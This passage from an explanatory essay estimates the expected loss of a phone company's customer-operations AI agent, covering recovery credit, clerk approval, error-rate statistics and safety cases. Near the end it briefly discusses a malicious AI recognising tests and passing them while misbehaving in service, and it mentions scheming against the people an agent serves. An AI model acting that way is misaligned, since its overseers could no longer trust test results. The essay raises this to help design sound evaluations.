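The two methods differ by only about three errors a month, but crediting by class nearly doubles the estimated loss. Most of the increase comes from half a wrongly released number a month. With the blanket credit, the agent appears to be within the limit of 700, so the company would let it release numbers without approval. The blanket figure is close to the overall average of 47% from crediting by class, but the evaluator was wrong to apply it equally to every class of error.

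Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, derive nearly the same calculation from bank lending, where the loss on a bad loan depends on how much the bank recovers. They are economists at the US Federal Reserve, writing in a personal capacity. They reduce the severity of a harmful action by the chance of detecting it in time multiplied by the chance of remedying it once detected, which is the same quantity as dc. Their main example is also a customer-operations agent, and they set recovery to zero for irreversible transfers. Their numbers are illustrative too, so the paper supports the form of the calculation but not its inputs.

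The comparison also depends on how the evaluator scores severity. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve reliability metrics and weights violations at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity. With those weights for the three classes, credit by class would give a loss 13% higher than blanket credit does, rather than 87% higher. The worst error on this scale counts four times as much as the mildest, so the scale can't represent an error that is a thousand times as severe. However, the paper keeps safety out of its overall reliability score, because averaging could hide rare, severe harm.

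### An approver for irreversible changes

The company now has a clerk approve every number release. In a test with planted errors, the clerk misses 10% of them. Approval counts as prevention, so the recovery credit for releases stays at zero.

If the clerk is no more likely to miss the agent's real errors than the planted ones, wrong releases cost 1 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 units a month, and the total loss is 45 + 144 + 100 = 289. But the clerk may rely on the agent's summary of what the customer wanted. With moderate dependence, THERP's equation raises the miss rate to about 23%, and the total loss to about 418. With high dependence, the clerk misses 55% and the total is 739, which is over the limit. (The minimum joint probability that some nuclear analysts apply would change nothing, because an error and a miss together are already far more likely than that.)

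So the company doesn't need to know the exact level of dependence. The other two classes account for 189 units, which leaves 511 for wrong releases. That means the clerk can miss up to 51% of the agent's real errors.

The clerk also has to act before the release takes effect. Nagaraj and Lee prove that only prevention works against irreversible harm, but the proof assumes that review can't intercept the action. In their simulation, however, a reviewer blocks 90% of the harmful actions reviewed. A smaller share of actions gets reviewed when the system flags many at once, so the company should also test the clerk on busy days.

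Errors can also become more frequent at the same time as recovery becomes less likely. In the same simulation, an attack makes harmful actions more frequent, cuts the chance of recovery from 85% to 25% and widens the damage. The expected financial loss is $1,775 per session, 2.1 times the $838 calculated by multiplying the averages.

An ordinary bad month can do the same. Suppose that in one month in ten, a confusing new price plan causes the agent to get 5.5% of restorable changes wrong and correct none of those errors. In the other months it gets 0.5% wrong and corrects 56% of those errors. The monthly error and recovery rates still average 1% and 50%. From those averages, the evaluator would expect 45 uncorrected errors a month, but the true average is 67.5. To avoid this mistake, the evaluator can divide total corrections across all months by total errors, which gives a recovery rate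 of 25%.

The monthly loss also varies widely around its average of 418. In about four months out of five, no wrong release gets past the clerk and the loss is around 189. In the fifth, one does, and the loss is around 1,189. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that a risk can look low per interaction and high over a year. Here, only about 1 in 44,000 of the agent's changes is a wrong release that the clerk misses, but the chance of at least one in a year is 94%. If the company also required an average of no more than one missed wrong release a year, the approver wouldn't be enough, because the expected number is 2.7.

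### The autonomy level each class could bear

As before, approving a number release takes ten minutes and approving anything else takes one minute. The assumptions behind the table are moderate dependence and a 10% miss rate in tests for every class.

| Class | Loss without approval | Approval hours a month | Loss avoided per hour | Suitable level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restorable | 45 | 150 | 0.2 | 5, observer |
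| Compensable | 144 | 15 | 7 | 4 or 5 |
| Irreversible | 1,000 | 17 | 46 | 4, approver |

The agent can make restorable changes at level 5, where people only watch, as long as someone checks a random sample. It needs approval for every release. Compensable changes fit within the limit with or without approval, so the choice depends on the cost of a clerk's time. Approval is worth it if an hour costs less than about 7 units.

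Recent proposals also tie supervision to reversibility. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agent actions into five classes, R0 to R4, and describes a gate that by default asks for approval for actions in class R2 or higher. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends labelling each class of action before deployment and requiring more independent review for actions that are harder to repair. Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy. They write that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when working autonomously.

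### Benchmark scores and double counting

Recovery credit has to apply to a raw error rate, but agent benchmarks usually report task success, which already counts runs where the agent recovered from its errors. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) reports that 663 of 1,294 successful runs (51%) by agents operating graphical interfaces contained at least one deviation or a loop that made no progress. Some of these runs only wasted time, but a success rate doesn't distinguish any of them from runs without these problems.

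Suppose the phone company audits its accounts at the end of a month, before introducing the approver, and finds 53 uncorrected errors. An evaluator who treats 0.53% as the raw error rate and applies the class credits again will expect only 29, even though the agent hasn't corrected any more errors.

Counting the clerk's review twice produces a larger error. If the clerk was already approving releases during the audit period, the records will contain about 0.23 wrong releases a month, because the clerk has already caught the rest. Multiplying by the clerk's miss rate again gives 0.05 and lowers the estimated total loss from 418 to 241.

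Success rates can also include runs with uncorrected errors. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tests agents on business tasks such as customer support and payments. For four systems, grading only the final reply overstated success by 10.5 to 11 percentage points, compared with also checking their actions and the resulting data. *RideWay* (2026) describes a successful run in which an agent cancelled and rebooked a trip that had already started.

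The remedy is to report errors and recovery separately. *Replan for Error Recovery* (2026), a study of models that control robots, separately measures whether a model completes the task, avoids new errors and corrects an error present at the start. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) labels errors step by step, so a raw error rate can be calculated. However, it counts a run as recovered if the agent eventually solves the task, even though the error may remain.

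### Getting a raw error rate from traces

A trace is a record of an agent's messages, actions and results. The phone company can calculate both rates from its traces in four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of changes from the billing system's own log, not from the agent's reports.
2. Read what the customer asked for, and mark each change right or wrong as it stood when the agent made it.
3. For each wrong change, write down what the account must look like for the error to be gone. Then find out whether the account reached that state, when, and who corrected it.
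4. Divide the wrong changes by all the changes sampled to get the raw error rate. Divide the errors that the agent fully corrected in time by all the wrong changes to get the recovery rate. Do this separately for each class.

The third step follows Duan and colleagues, who set a recovery criterion for every error and treat several failed attempts to correct an error as part of that error. Without such rules, one person could count one error in a trace where another counts four.

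They might also disagree about where an error began. In 37 of 88 failed runs, Wang and colleagues placed the origin earlier than the step that human labellers had marked as decisive. Because the origin and the decisive step can differ, the company has to choose one definition before it starts counting. It should also record whether a cue reached the agent, since an agent that ignores cues needs a different fix from one that never receives them. Wang and colleagues found that evidence against the error had appeared before the failure in 72% of failed runs, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it.

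A sample of 2,000 changes would contain about 20 errors, which would put the error rate between roughly 0.6% and 1.5%. Searching the log for changes that the agent later reversed would be quicker, but it would find only corrected errors. Incident reports are also incomplete. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, accept them as evidence of causes but not of rates, because the reports don't record how much work the system did without incident.

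### How many errors the credit needs

The earlier figure of 299 corrections in a row, needed to support a recovery rate of 99%, comes from a general rule. If an agent misses a share u of its recoveries, the chance that it corrects all of n errors is (1 − u)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for u gives the 95% upper bound on the miss rate:

u ≈ 3/n

A bound of 1% requires about 300 errors with no misses. At a 1% error rate, the agent would make that many in 30,000 changes, or three months of work. One miss raises the requirement to 473 errors, and two raise it to 628. Compensable changes alone produce nine errors a month, so reaching 300 would take almost three years.

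*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same bound to tests for harmful output. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the test shows only that the rate is below 0.57%. If the true rate were 0.1%, a test with 313 prompts would produce no harmful answers 73% of the time.

The errors also have to be different from one another. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) finds that one of the zero or near-zero results published by AI developers comes from repeated attempts at a single task, and another from tasks with 30 attempts each. Errors may also cluster, for example after a software update. Pan and colleagues analysed how often test drivers or systems ended autonomous driving, and found that one company's monthly counts varied about three times as much as they would if the events were independent.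 If the agent's error counts vary twice as much as they would if the errors were independent, the company needs about twice as many errors for the same precision.

A 50% credit needs much less evidence than a claim of 99%. If the agent corrects 45 of 90 restorable errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from 40% to 60%. If it corrects 2 of 9 compensable errors, the interval runs from 3% to 60%. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* suggests using the upper confidence bound on a harm's probability as a cautious estimate, which here means the lower bound on recovery. The loss is then 54 + 175 + 229 = 458, still well under 700.

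The 3/n bound holds only if the company chose n in advance. If it restarts the count after every miss until it gets 300 corrections in a row, an agent that misses 1% of its errors will eventually pass. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays et al., 2026) uses a betting scheme that lets testers look at the results after every run. In a simplified version for missed recoveries, the evaluator starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.01 for each corrected error and by 0.01 for each miss. If the agent misses 1% or more, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The evaluator can therefore accept the 1% bound as soon as the stake reaches 20. Without a miss, that takes 302 corrections, three more than a fixed-length test. But each miss takes another 463 corrections to make up, so in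 practice it is better to combine bets of different sizes, as the paper does.

They use the scheme to estimate the chance that the next run will contain a kind of failure nobody has seen before. Using records of real coding sessions, they needed an average of 3,045 to show that this chance was below 10%. They acknowledge that sampling can't put an upper limit on the harm from a failure too rare to appear in the sample. The phone company's estimate has the same gap, because it includes only the kinds of error the company has listed.

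All these bounds also assume the agent behaves the same way in tests and in service. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) disputes this for an AI that might be malicious. If such an AI misbehaved at random in 1% of tasks, about 1,000 clean tests would cut the odds of malice from even to less than 1 in 20,000. But a malicious AI that can recognise tests could pass all of them. The bounds are therefore more useful for mistakes than for deliberate misbehaviour.

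### Which input drives the decision

The starting point for the sensitivity test is the loss of 418 with an approver and moderate dependence. Each row changes one assumption.

| Change | Loss | Within 700? |
|---|---|---|
| No credit for restorable errors | 463 | Yes |
| No credit for compensable errors | 454 | Yes |
| No recovery credit at all | 499 | Yes |
| Clerk misses 20% of planted errors, not 10% | 503 | Yes |
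| A wrong release costs 2,000 units, not 1,000 | 646 | Yes |
| High dependence, not moderate | 739 | No |
| Error rate of 2% in every class | 835 | No |
| 1% of "restorable" changes are really irreversible | 1,317 | No |

Recovery credit doesn't affect the decision, because the agent passes even if it never corrects an error. Never correcting one is a realistic possibility, since most of the models that Dokme and colleagues tested on similar errors corrected none without help. Even if the company spent three months collecting 300 errors to prove excellent recovery, the agent's autonomy levels would stay the same.

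Sorting the changes correctly matters far more. If 90 of the 9,000 supposedly restorable changes can't be undone, the agent makes them without approval and the loss more than triples. It takes 29 such changes to push the loss over the limit. The company can check its sorting with little effort, because it can examine any change and not just the wrong ones. If a random check of 1,000 supposedly restorable changes finds none misclassified, then by the 3/n rule the total misclassified among the 9,000 is below about 27.

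The clerk's miss rate on real errors is also fairly easy to test. The agent makes only one wrong release a month, so the company would have to recreate the agent's typical misunderstandings in copies of real accounts. If the clerk misses no more than 6 of 20 recreated errors, the company can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 51%.

The company could also make releases less dangerous by keeping each released number for a month before giving it to someone else, so that staff had time to reverse a wrong release. Reversing half of the wrong releases that the clerk missed would cut the total loss from 418 to 303.

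Recovery credit would determine whether the agent is judged safe to deploy if each restorable error added 5 units of loss instead of 1. The loss would then be 598 with the credits and 859 without them, and the evidence for the 50% credit would be worth collecting.

*Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) calculates that a robot completes a five-step task 33% of the time without retries and 91% of the time when a model checks each step and triggers retries. The 91% figure also depends heavily on one input, the checker's measured accuracy of 93%. All of the checker's mistakes were false reports of success, which either prevent a needed retry or stop an action too early.

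### Using the estimate in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example in which a system with a risk score of 0.18 is acceptable because the organisation's threshold is 0.25. Comparing 418 with 700 has the same form. It also has the weakness that the paper identifies in statistical arguments, their sensitivity to assumptions of independence and stable conditions.

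*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes event trees with a probability on each branch, much like those in THERP. But according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, analysts of catastrophic AI risk typically discuss uncertainty or compare scenarios without assigning explicit probabilities. The sensitivity table also compares scenarios without giving their probabilities. The company could assign them, for example 30% to low dependence, 50% to moderate and 20% to high. The average loss would then be about 457, with a 20% chance that the true figure exceeds the limit. Those probabilities would be guesses, but a reviewer could challenge them.

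The safety case should also show how strong the evidence for each credit is. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (2026) grades recovery mechanisms by whether anyone has documented, demonstrated, evaluated or exercised them, where "exercised" requires a report from a real run or incident. The phone company could withhold credit for a refund process until someone had at least evaluated it.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) recommends listing the simplifications in a safety case and asking whether each is "true enough" for the decision. The paper applies this to a fictional robotics company that wants to use a coding agent. The example covers scheming, where an agent deliberately works against the people it serves, so a company would still need a separate argument about mistakes.

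One simplification in the phone company's case fails that test. The calculation assumes a 1% error rate in every class, but Rabanser and colleagues found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations in simulated customer service. If the agent gets 3% of compensable changes wrong, it makes 27 such errors a month and leaves 21.6 of them uncorrected, for a loss of 432 units. The total loss rises to 706, just over the limit. The company should therefore measure the error rate for charges and refunds separately before it lets the agent make them without approval.
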